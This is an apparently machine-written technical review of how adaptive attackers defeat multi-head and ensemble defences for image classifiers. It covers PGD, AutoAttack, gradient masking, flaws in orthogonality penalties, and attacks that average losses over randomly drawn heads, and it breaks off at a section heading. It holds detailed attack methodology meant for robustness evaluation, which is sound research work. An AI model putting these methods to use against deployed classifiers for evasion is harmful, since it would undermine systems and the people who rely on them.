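# Adaptive attacks on multi-head defences: testing whether robustness from diverse heads survives an informed attacker

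## What multi-head defences are and what an adaptive attacker knows

A multi-head defence is an image classifier with several output layers, which its designers train to differ from each other. It is meant to resist adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier assign them to the wrong class. The designers hope that an alteration that fools one output layer will not fool the others. These defences often look strong under standard tests but do much worse against attackers who have studied the design.

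The backbone is the set of shared layers that turns an image into features, a list of numbers describing the image. A head is an output layer that turns those features into one score per class. A member is one complete classifier inside the defence, which can be a head with its backbone, a branch, or in some designs a separate network. The diversity mechanism is whatever the designers do in training to make the members differ.

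*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Orthogonal Diversity* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2020) describes a compact multi-head defence called DIO. Its backbone *g* turns an image *x* into features *z* = *g*(*x*), and several linear heads take the same features as input. Each head multiplies *z* by its own weight matrix and adds a constant to produce the class scores. The heads could converge on the same weights, so DIO adds an orthogonality penalty, a training loss that pushes the weights of different heads towards a zero inner product. For each prediction, the network draws one head at random and returns its answer, an inference rule called random head selection. Other defences use an aggregation rule, which combines the outputs of all members by averaging or voting.

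### Measuring an attack

An attacker starts from an image *x* with true class *y* and looks for a nearby image that the classifier gets wrong. An image is nearby if its distance from *x* is within a limit, epsilon. Distance is usually measured by the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value in the image. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, with epsilon at 8/255. A standard image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower every value by up to eight.

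Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues adopted this budget of 8/255 for *RobustBench*, their public leaderboard of robust models, along with a budget of 0.5 in the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1). Older papers often write 0.031, practically the same as 8/255. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still tests a new defence at 8/255. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that real attackers need not respect such a limit, but argue that a model that fails within it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

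Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within epsilon. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so researchers run an attack and report the share of images that the classifier still gets right.

### PGD and AutoAttack

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It takes repeated small steps that raise the classifier's loss, and after each one it pulls the image back inside the permitted region. In the maximum norm, the step that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use is

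$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $f(x_t)$ is the classifier's output for it, and $y$ is the true class. $L$ is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. Taking the sign keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount, the step size $\alpha$. $B$ is the set of all images within epsilon of the original, and $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ returns the closest point in that set. For the maximum norm, this means clipping any pixel value that is more than epsilon from its original back to the limit.

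The attack usually starts from a random point in $B$. The number in a name such as PGD-20 is the number of steps. Fang and colleagues generate training images with ten steps of 2/255, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. That evidence came from networks with no special mechanisms at prediction time, and PGD has failed badly on some later defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a classifier gives nearly all its probability to the right class, the cross-entropy gradient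 can round to exactly zero in floating-point arithmetic. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any decisions.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm on a loss built from the gap between two class scores, normalised so that rescaling the scores has no effect, and aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
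- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, again with nine target classes;
- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the class scores and makes up to 5,000 queries.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than their original papers reported for all but one, and for 13 of them the difference exceeded ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack but 0.00% against the score-gap attack at the same epsilon.

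Croce and Hein offer the suite as a minimal test. For randomised defences, they average 20 gradients before each PGD step and leave out FAB. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised classifiers from their leaderboard because they know of no standard evaluation that works reliably on them. A defence with random head selection is therefore excluded from the main public benchmark, and its reputation depends on the attacks its authors and critics have built.

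### Adversarial training as the baseline

Any new defence has a rival to beat. Adversarial training feeds the network attacked images during training, with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the perturbation $\delta$ that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. In practice, PGD finds the perturbations. The resulting CIFAR-10 network had about 46% accuracy against white-box attacks in 2017, and AutoAttack later reduced the public version's accuracy to 44.04%. Few defences in this field lose so little accuracy under years of scrutiny.

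The baseline has risen a good deal since. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images, from a large network trained on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at 8/255, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% and a best of 75.28%. These models give up some accuracy on unaltered images, where they average 7.59 points below undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture.

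Designers often combine a diversity mechanism with adversarial training. A robust accuracy of 55% for the combination does not show whether the extra heads help unless it is compared with that of the same network trained adversarially without them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that many such combined defences were less robust than adversarial training alone. This can happen when the added components prevent the training attack from finding adversarial examples, so the network never learns to resist them.

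### Why differing members looked promising

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image computed to fool one network also fools another that the attacker had no access to. But transfer is imperfect. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64% accuracy against transfer and other black-box attacks, 18 percentage points more than against an attacker with its gradients. If ordinary differences between networks already weaken transferred attacks, deliberate differences might weaken them further, and a defence could then combine several members that no single perturbation fools at once. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence of this kind, in which each member learns a slightly different task to keep adversarial examples from transferring between them.

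The weak point in the argument is the assumption that if attacks rarely transfer between members, no image fools both. Even if images that fool member 1 rarely fool member 2, some other image within epsilon may fool both. An attacker who has both members can search for that image directly by raising their losses together.

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) gives a small demonstration with randomised ensembles, which answer each query with a randomly drawn network. When the networks shared an architecture and had ordinary training, standard PGD found perturbations that worked on all of them, even though it did not account for the random draw. An ensemble of more diverse networks resisted standard PGD, but under AutoAttack its accuracy fell to slightly below the average robust accuracy of its members. The main effect of the diversity was therefore to hinder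 standard PGD.

### What the attacker knows

Carlini and colleagues describe a threat model by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker facing a multi-head defence usually aims for any wrong answer and can change the pixels within epsilon. Carlini and colleagues base the attacker's knowledge on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a small, replaceable secret is public.

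For a multi-head defence, this means the attacker knows the architecture, the number of heads, every weight, the orthogonality penalty and the inference rule. Under random head selection, the attacker also knows the probability of each head, but not which one the defence will draw for the next prediction. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) likewise assume that the attacker has full access to the network and the defence, but knows only the distribution of any randomness at test time.

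A defence that draws a head at random for each query can legitimately keep the draw secret, because each draw is used only once. A fixed choice of head is not a legitimate secret, since an attacker with all the weights could identify the head by comparing the defence's answers with those of each head. Even with a fresh draw, secrecy gives little protection. An attacker who guesses among ten equally likely heads is right one time in ten, and doesn't need to guess if a perturbation fools all ten.

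An attack with this access is a white-box attack, but it is adaptive only if someone designs it for the particular defence. Standard PGD, run on whichever head the network draws at each step, has full white-box access but isn't adaptive because it doesn't account for the defence's multiple heads.

### Upper bounds and gradient masking

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists for that image, but a failed attack might have found one with a different method or settings. Better attacks can therefore only lower the figure. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one training method scored 51.31% under PGD-50 and 42.43% under AutoAttack, both at 8/255. Certification methods prove a lower bound, but it is often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for networks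 not trained for certification.

Gradient masking is the best-known reason for a large gap between measured and true robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines it as occurring when the local gradient gives no useful guidance towards the nearest adversarial examples. PGD then wanders or stalls. The adversarial examples still exist, as Carlini and colleagues stress, and an attacker may reach them with a different loss or without gradients.

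Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes of gradient masking. Some defences contain operations with no usable derivative or with numerical faults. Some chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Others, such as random head selection, are random, so a gradient from one draw poorly reflects the average behaviour. Attackers usually handle randomness with expectation over transformation, which averages the loss or gradient over many draws before each step. An orthogonality penalty alone does not necessarily mask gradients, so an evaluator has to test for masking in each case.

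### Adaptive evaluation since 2017

Past results give good reason to distrust a defence that has been tested only against standard attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces the pattern of failed defences to work by Carlini and Wagner, who evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on designs that obscured their gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, while adversarial training kept 47% accuracy.

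Authors responded by attacking their own work. By the count of Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The evaluations were still too weak. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen recent defences from the main conferences and circumvented every one, with tools that were already well known. Three of the thirteen were ensembles:

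| Defence | How the members differ | Accuracy the designers reported | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Each learns a different task | 57% at epsilon 0.031 | under 5% at 0.031 |
| Ensemble Diversity | A training term spreads their scores for the wrong classes | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
| EMPIR | Each stores numbers at a different precision | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |

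The Ensemble Diversity result is the most instructive of these for defences that work through a training penalty. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the defence's loss that should mask gradients. The original PGD tests had stopped after ten steps, well before the attack converged. Using larger steps, more steps, repeated starts and one attack of a different kind reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

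Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", but in 2021 Yao and colleagues built a tool that partly automates the design of such attacks, as *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes. The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* later tested whether language-model agents could break published defences given their code. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of simplified exercises, using models that have since been surpassed. Designers can therefore no longer rely on a shortage of people with the time to attack their defences.

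### The question in measurable terms

To test whether an attack designed for a diversity mechanism regains the success that the mechanism took away, robust accuracy must be measured at the same epsilon in three cases: a single-head network with the same training but no diversity mechanism under a standard attack, the multi-head defence under the same standard attack, and the multi-head defence under an adaptive attack.

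Suppose a single-head network classifies 50% of images correctly under attack, while the multi-head defence scores 60% under a non-adaptive attack and 52% under an adaptive one. The adaptive attack has removed eight points of the defence's apparent ten-point gain. A stronger adaptive attack could remove the other two, so how far to trust them depends on how thoroughly the defence has been attacked. It also depends on whether the single-head network has faced its own strongest attack. If a better attack lowered that network's accuracy from 50% to 48%, the defence would be four points ahead at 52%.

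## Working out what the orthogonality penalty constrains

Before designing an adaptive attack, an attacker needs to know which quantity the penalty acts on and how the defence turns its members' outputs into a prediction. Designers have applied such penalties to weights, features, class probabilities and input gradients. Some of these are only loosely related to whether one perturbation can fool every member.

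### The losses of DIO and BORT

Fang and colleagues treat each DIO head as one long vector. Head $i$ has a weight matrix $W^i$ with one column per class, and stacking the columns gives $\mathrm{vec}(W^i)$. For $L$ heads on a backbone $g$, the training loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} L_{ce}\big(h^i(g(x)), y\big) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} \big\langle \mathrm{vec}(W^i), \mathrm{vec}(W^j) \big\rangle^2 \;+\; \beta L_d$$

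The first term is the cross-entropy of every head. The second is the orthogonality penalty, which does not depend on the constants that the heads add to their scores. $L_d$ is a margin loss, explained below. Both coefficients are 0.1, and the networks have between 10 and 40 heads.

Because DIO uses only one randomly drawn head for each prediction, Fang and colleagues insist that it is not an ensemble, and they don't expect its heads to disagree. They argue instead that a backbone that serves many different heads learns better features. They report nearly the same accuracy for every head and conclude that all heads benefit equally, but heads that were near-copies of each other would also have nearly the same accuracy.

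Huang, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, describe a defence called BORT that shares much less. An image passes through one shared convolutional layer and then through one of four branches, each a complete WideResNet, a standard image classifier. The network picks the branch at random with equal probability. (Huang and colleagues call the shared layer a "head"; in the terms used here it is the backbone.)

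BORT's penalty acts on features. The branches train one after another, and branch $k$ has the extra loss

$$L_{BO} = \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \left| \frac{f_1^j(x') \cdot f_1^k(x')}{\|f_1^j(x')\| \, \|f_1^k(x')\|} \right|$$

Here $f_1^j(x')$ is the output of the first block of layers in branch $j$, and $x'$ is an adversarial image that PGD computed against branch $k$. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for orthogonal vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

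DIO does not divide its inner product by length. Halving all the head weights therefore cuts the penalty to a sixteenth without changing any angle, and doubling the backbone's features can restore the scores. Because a small penalty is weak evidence that the heads are orthogonal, an attacker should compute the cosines directly.

Huang and colleagues rely heavily on random routing. They argue that optimisation-based white-box attacks fail because the choice of branch has no derivative, so each attack step can target only one branch. With a differentiable choice, they add, the network would "still be very vulnerable". But an attacker who has the weights can bypass the routing, compute the gradient of each branch and average the four gradients. In Huang and colleagues' ablation, adding the penalty to a four-branch network raises robust accuracy by only 0.9 points. Fang and colleagues compare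 ten penalised heads with a single head, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of the extra heads.

### Identical classifiers with orthogonal weights

A small example shows how little DIO's penalty guarantees. Suppose the backbone produces two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and there are two classes. The heads add no constants, and their weights are:

| | Class 1 weights | Class 2 weights | Class 1 score | Class 2 score |
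|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | $z_1 + z_2$ | $-z_1 + z_2$ |
| Head 2 | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | $z_1 - z_2$ | $-z_1 - z_2$ |

The stacked vectors are (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, −1). Their inner product is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the penalty is zero. Yet in both heads the class 1 score minus the class 2 score is $2z_1$, so both choose class 1 whenever the first feature is positive. Class probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so the two heads also have the same probabilities, loss and input gradient for every image, and any perturbation that fools one also fools the other.

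The example works because adding the same vector to all of a head's class weights does not change its probabilities. The two heads differ only in that vector, which is (0, 1) for head 1 and (0, −1) for head 2.

The construction extends to more heads. Write the weights of head $i$ for class $c$ as $v_c + u_i$, where the $v_c$ are the same for all heads and sum to zero over the $K$ classes. The inner product of heads $i$ and $j$ is then

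$$\sum_c \|v_c\|^2 + K \, u_i \cdot u_j$$

and it vanishes if $u_i \cdot u_j = -\sum_c \|v_c\|^2 / K$. Suitable vectors exist for $L$ heads whenever the backbone has at least $L-1$ features. Ten identical heads on a 512-feature backbone can therefore have zero penalty.

Training will not necessarily produce those ten heads. Their weight vectors would have to be, on average, at least 3.2 times as long as without the added part, and weight decay, a routine training term that shrinks weights, discourages that. The orthogonality penalty imposes only 45 conditions, one per pair of heads, on the 51,200 weights of ten heads with 512 features and ten classes.

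### Near-orthogonality in high dimension

Even without a penalty, random vectors in high dimension are close to orthogonal. The typical cosine (root mean square) between two with $d$ entries is $1/\sqrt{d}$. A head with 512 features and 10 classes has 5,120 weights, so the typical cosine between two random heads is about 0.014. For ten such heads of unit length, the penalty would add about 0.0018 to the training loss at $\alpha = 0.1$.

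Fang and colleagues recognise the problem and state it as a lemma. For vectors $u$ and $v$ whose $d$ entries are independent normal variables with variance $1/d$,

$$P\big(|\langle u, v \rangle| \geq \varepsilon\big) \leq 4 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2 d}{8}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a threshold on the inner product, not the size of a perturbation. With 5,120 entries, the chance that the inner product exceeds 0.1 in absolute value is at most 0.7%.

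Their answer is the margin loss. For each image that head $i$ classifies correctly, the margin is

$$M_i = \min_{c \neq y} \frac{|s^i_c - s^i_y|}{\|W^i_c\|}$$

where $s^i_c$ is the head's score for class $c$ and $W^i_c$ holds its weights for that class. The fraction compares a wrong class with the true class $y$, and the minimum picks out the closest rival. $L_d$ is the average of $\max(0, \tau - M_i)$ over the heads, so a head adds to the loss until its margin reaches a target $\tau$. Fang and colleagues argue that heads with a margin come from a smaller set than all random vectors. Near-orthogonality should be less automatic in that set, which would give the penalty more to do.

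The argument has gaps. Its inequality makes small inner products at least as likely in the smaller set, which is the opposite of its conclusion. The two identical heads above also satisfy the margin loss. Both have a margin of $\sqrt{2}\,|z_1|$. With $\tau$ at 0.2, the setting for DIO's ten-head CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, both losses are therefore zero once $|z_1|$ exceeds 0.14. The margin loss also measures distance in feature space, so a backbone can widen the margin by scaling up its features without changing the size of the smallest image change that crosses the boundary.

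### Trained heads on a fixed backbone

Trained heads behave quite differently from random vectors. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026) trained 32 linear heads on the frozen features of a small CIFAR-10 network, using five of the ten classes. They wanted to detect unfamiliar inputs from disagreement among the heads, and did not run adversarial attacks. Without a penalty, the average absolute cosine between the heads' stacked weights was about 0.96, so the heads were nearly parallel. A penalty on the squared cosines, close to DIO's, reduced the average to 0.019. Random vectors with the same number of entries (1,280) would average about 0.022.

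DIO's penalty may therefore constrain the heads even without a margin loss, since training makes them more similar. But orthogonal weights did not produce very different predictions. In a comparison with ten members, Gillis and colleagues found that the variance of the predicted probabilities across members was 0.000054 for the penalised heads and 0.022 for separately trained networks. A penalised head's probability for a class typically differed from the group average by 0.007, compared with 0.15 for a separate network.

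DIO trains its backbone together with its heads, so its figures could differ. An attacker can check this for a particular network by running its heads on the same images and comparing the probabilities they output.

### What a shared backbone passes on

The penalty also leaves out the path from the image to the features. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the backbone's features with respect to the pixel values. By the chain rule, the input gradient of head $i$'s loss is

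$$\nabla_x L_i = J^\top \nabla_z L_i, \qquad \nabla_z L_i = \sum_c (p^i_c - y_c)\, W^i_c$$

where $p^i_c$ is the head's probability for class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. The inner product of two heads' input gradients is then

$$\nabla_x L_i \cdot \nabla_x L_j = (\nabla_z L_i)^\top J J^\top (\nabla_z L_j)$$

All heads share $J$, which doesn't appear in the penalty. DIO takes the inner product of two heads' weights for each class and constrains only the sum over classes. The gradients also mix weights for different classes, in proportions that change from image to image.

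The backbone can make orthogonal directions in feature space nearly parallel in pixel space. Suppose two heads have orthogonal feature gradients, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and $JJ^\top$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so the first feature is ten times as sensitive to the input as the second. The input gradients then have inner product 100 − 1 = 99 and squared length 101 each, so their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. One PGD step would raise both losses, each almost as fast as a step designed for that head alone.

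A larger problem for DIO is that every head receives the same perturbed features, $g(x+\delta)$. If the attacker perturbs a picture of a dog so that it has the same features as an ordinary picture of a cat, each head produces the same output for both pictures. The heads are accurate on ordinary pictures, so nearly all of them classify the dog as a cat. Only the backbone can prevent this, by making such a perturbation impossible within epsilon.

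This argument applies only weakly to BORT's branches, because they share a single layer and compute most of their features separately. Their penalty can be evaded in a different way, because it compares each entry of one branch's features only with the same entry in another branch. If one branch stored its information in the first half of its channels and another stored the same information in the second half, the cosine would be zero, and the later layers could learn to read either half. Gillis and colleagues tested a stricter penalty on the correlation between every entry of one member's features and every entry of another's. Rearranging channels does not evade this penalty, and in the ten-member comparison the variance of the predictions rose to 0.0093, less than half that of separate networks.

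### Penalising predictions or gradients instead

Other designers penalise quantities closer to the members' behaviour, usually in ensembles of separate networks that combine their outputs. One such method is adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), listed as Ensemble Diversity in the earlier table of broken defences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applies it to the non-maximal predictions, which are the probabilities of the wrong classes when a member is right. The members can still agree on the true class, so the diversity need not reduce accuracy. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives the term that ADP rewards in training as a weighted sum of the entropy of the combined prediction, which measures how widely it spreads probability over the classes, and the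 logarithm of the diversity of the wrong-class predictions. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), ADP pushes the wrong-class predictions towards mutual orthogonality. Probabilities are never negative, so members whose wrong-class predictions are orthogonal must favour different wrong classes. That is a small obstacle to an attacker who accepts any wrong answer, since three members can all be wrong while naming three different classes.

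Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalise the input gradients themselves. Their gradient alignment loss, GAL, is

$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x L_a, \nabla_x L_b)\big)$$

Gradient Alignment Loss (GAL) is a smooth approximation of the largest cosine between any two members' loss gradients. GAL uses signed cosines, so its ideal for two members is −1, where a small step that raises one loss lowers the other. With five members, the number Kariyappa and Qureshi used in their experiments, the cosines cannot all be below −0.25. They designed GAL against attackers who lack the weights, and tested it only with adversarial images computed on other networks.

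Near-zero cosines between input gradients may not distinguish a penalised ensemble from an ordinary one. Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, expect independently trained networks to have roughly orthogonal input gradients. They argue that as an ensemble grows, minimising pairwise cosines becomes equivalent to training the members separately. Even when the gradients are orthogonal, about one in $2^n$ directions lowers the confidence of all $n$ members in the true class. An attacker with the gradients can compute such a direction rather than search for one at random.

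Gradients also change as the image moves. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, show that two decision boundaries can lie very close together while the gradients are orthogonal almost everywhere. Their defence therefore has two penalties for each pair of members:

$$\lambda_a \left|\cos(\nabla_x L_a, \nabla_x L_b)\right| + \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty \leq r} \big( \|\nabla_{\hat{x}} L_a\|_2 + \|\nabla_{\hat{x}} L_b\|_2 \big)$$

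Yang and colleagues use the absolute value to make orthogonal gradients the ideal, because they argue that opposite gradients make members contradict each other. For the second term, training finds the point within a small radius $r$ of the image where the losses are steepest, then flattens them.

Their ablation shows why evaluators should not rely on single-step attacks. Against a single gradient step at epsilon 0.02, a CIFAR-10 ensemble trained with the cosine penalty alone kept 56.1% accuracy, compared with 44.2% for the full method. Against 50 steps of PGD at epsilon 0.01, it kept 0.0%, while the full method kept 50.5%. The cosine penalty alone gave no protection once the attacker could recompute the gradient, even with half the perturbation budget. The full method's accuracy under PGD fell to 15.1% at epsilon 0.02, which is still well below the usual 8/255 (about 0.031).

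LOTOS, by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, compares corresponding layers. Every linear layer has an input direction that it stretches most, its top singular vector. For layers with matrices $A$ and $B$ in two members, and top singular vectors $v$ and $v'$, the penalty in its simplest form is

$$\max\big(0, \|Av'\| - m\big) + \max\big(0, \|Bv\| - m\big)$$

The penalty is zero when each layer maps the direction that the other stretches most to a vector of length at most $m$. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that one direction per layer was enough, and that penalising only the first layer often worked about as well. The method does not suit a network like DIO, whose members share their first layer.

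LOTOS was designed to solve a problem with smooth ensemble members. Limiting how far each layer can stretch its input made individual networks more robust, but attacks then transferred between them more often. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) restates that finding. It seems to conflict with TRS, which uses smoothness to reduce transfer. The likely explanation is that smoothness makes gradients a better guide to what happens further from the image, so attacks transfer well between smooth members with similar gradients and poorly between those with orthogonal gradients.

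LOTOS raised the robust accuracy of nine-member ensembles to 45.1%, compared with 27.5% with the stretch limits alone, but the attacks in that test came from separately trained networks. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used white-box attacks only to measure transfer from one member to another, so the results don't show how the ensemble would fare against an attack on all its members together.

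### Two measurements before the attack

Whatever the designers penalise, the attacker should measure the cosines between members' input gradients and the rate at which attacks transfer between members.

The cosines should be measured at the original images and at several points along a PGD run, because the TRS ablation shows that measurements at the starting point alone can be uninformative. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so two random gradients would have a typical cosine of about 0.018. The most informative comparison is with the same architecture trained without the penalty. If its cosines are similar, the penalty has had little effect on the gradients.

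For transfer, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues use a conditional rate. Among images that members $F$ and $G$ both classify correctly and for which the attack on $F$ succeeds, it is the share that also fool $G$:

$$P\big(G(x_F) \neq y \;\big|\; F(x) = G(x) = y,\; F(x_F) \neq y\big)$$

Here $x_F$ is the image computed against $F$. Yang and colleagues instead count images that fool both members as a share of all images, so their measure depends on the strength of the attack as well as on transfer. If an attack fools $F$ on half the images and 80% of those also fool $G$, the conditional rate is 80% and the joint rate is 40%.

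An attack on any one member will defeat most of the defence if the conditional rate is high, but the attacker must target all the members together if it is low. The table lists what to look for in each design.

| Defence | Quantity penalised | Inference rule | What the attacker should measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIO | Squared inner products of the heads' stacked weights, plus a margin loss | One head at random | Input-gradient cosines between heads; transfer from each head to the rest |
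| BORT | Absolute cosines of the branches' first-block features | One of four branches at random | Input-gradient cosines between branches; transfer between branches |
| ADP | Similarity of wrong-class probabilities | Combined outputs | Input-gradient cosines; transfer, counting any wrong class as a success |
| GAL | Signed cosines of input gradients | Combined outputs | Cosines along a PGD run; white-box transfer between members |
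| TRS | Absolute cosines of input gradients, plus steepness of the losses nearby | Combined outputs | Cosines along a PGD run at the full epsilon; transfer at the same epsilon |
| LOTOS | Response of each layer to the other member's most-stretched direction | Combined outputs | Input-gradient cosines of whole members; conditional transfer rate |

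## Attacking a defence that picks one head at random

DIO and BORT answer each query with a single member drawn at random. The attacker has to settle on a perturbation before the draw, so the value of a perturbation is the total probability of the members it fools. If the defence draws member $f_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, its robust accuracy is

$$A = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{L} \alpha_i \, \mathbf{1}\{f_i(x+\delta) = y\}\Big]$$

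The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the head gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the probability that the defence classifies the perturbed image correctly, which is also its expected accuracy on that image. A perturbation that fools three of ten equally likely heads lowers this probability to 70%.

### Averaging the losses exactly

The indicator has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack needs a smooth substitute. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation. With $L$ heads there are only $L$ possible draws, so the attacker can compute the average loss exactly instead of sampling:

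$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{L} \alpha_i \, L(f_i(x+\delta), y)$$

For a network like DIO, summing over all the heads takes little more compute than attacking one, because one pass through the backbone serves every head and one backward pass gives the gradient of the sum. Sampling heads instead would only add noise. With ten equally likely heads, twenty draws miss any given head 12% of the time.

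Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, used exact averaging to test their own defence, boosted adversarial training (BAT). BAT uses two separate networks, the first with standard adversarial training and the second with ordinary training on images that fool the first. It picks the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. Against 100 steps of PGD on the averaged loss, at epsilon 0.031 on CIFAR-10, BAT kept 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. The 13-point gain was an artefact of the attack, even though Pinot and colleagues had followed the advice on evaluating randomised defences.

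### Why the averaged loss can mislead

*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had already warned that an attack on the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, worked out why for linear members and two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Member $i$ has the score $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ and chooses class 1 if the score is positive. The gradient of the averaged logistic loss is then

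$$-y \sum_{i=1}^{L} \alpha_i \lambda_i w_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the probability that member $i$ gives to the wrong class. A single linear classifier with weights $\sum_i \alpha_i \lambda_i w_i$ would have a gradient in the same direction. Dbouk and Shanbhag call it an auxiliary classifier, and prove that every step of PGD on the averaged loss is identical to a step of ordinary PGD against it. Its weights change between steps because the $\lambda_i$ change. It may not match any member of the defence, and a perturbation that fools it may fool none of them.

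Two heads are enough to show the problem. Suppose the image has two pixel values, the true class is class 1, and the heads have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each head has a score of 1 on the unaltered image. The attacker may move the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.2, and the defence picks each head with probability 1/2.

The gradients of the two heads have equal length at the start, so the averaged gradient points along the diagonal. PGD follows it to (−0.85, −0.85), where both scores are 0.15. Both heads are still right, so the measured accuracy is 100%. An attacker who ignored the second head would move to (−1.2, 0), which lowers the first head's score to −0.2 and the expected accuracy to 50%. Fooling both heads would take a distance of at least 1.41, so 50% is the best result the attacker can get.

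PGD is optimising correctly here. The summed logistic loss of the two heads is 1.24 on the diagonal and 1.11 at (−1.2, 0), so the diagonal point does maximise the attacker's objective. More steps and random restarts lead to the same point. If the attack started at (−1.2, 0), which fools the first head, the gradient would move it along the edge of the permitted region to the diagonal, where the first head is right again.

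*Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) attributes the fault to the substitute loss. Averaging the indicator itself would be correct, since the attacker wants to raise the average error. With a smooth loss, two near misses can produce a higher total loss than one success and one clear failure. Averaging the heads' scores before computing the loss does not avoid the problem. Dbouk and Shanbhag tried both versions and found little or no difference.

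### A milder failure that a random start cures

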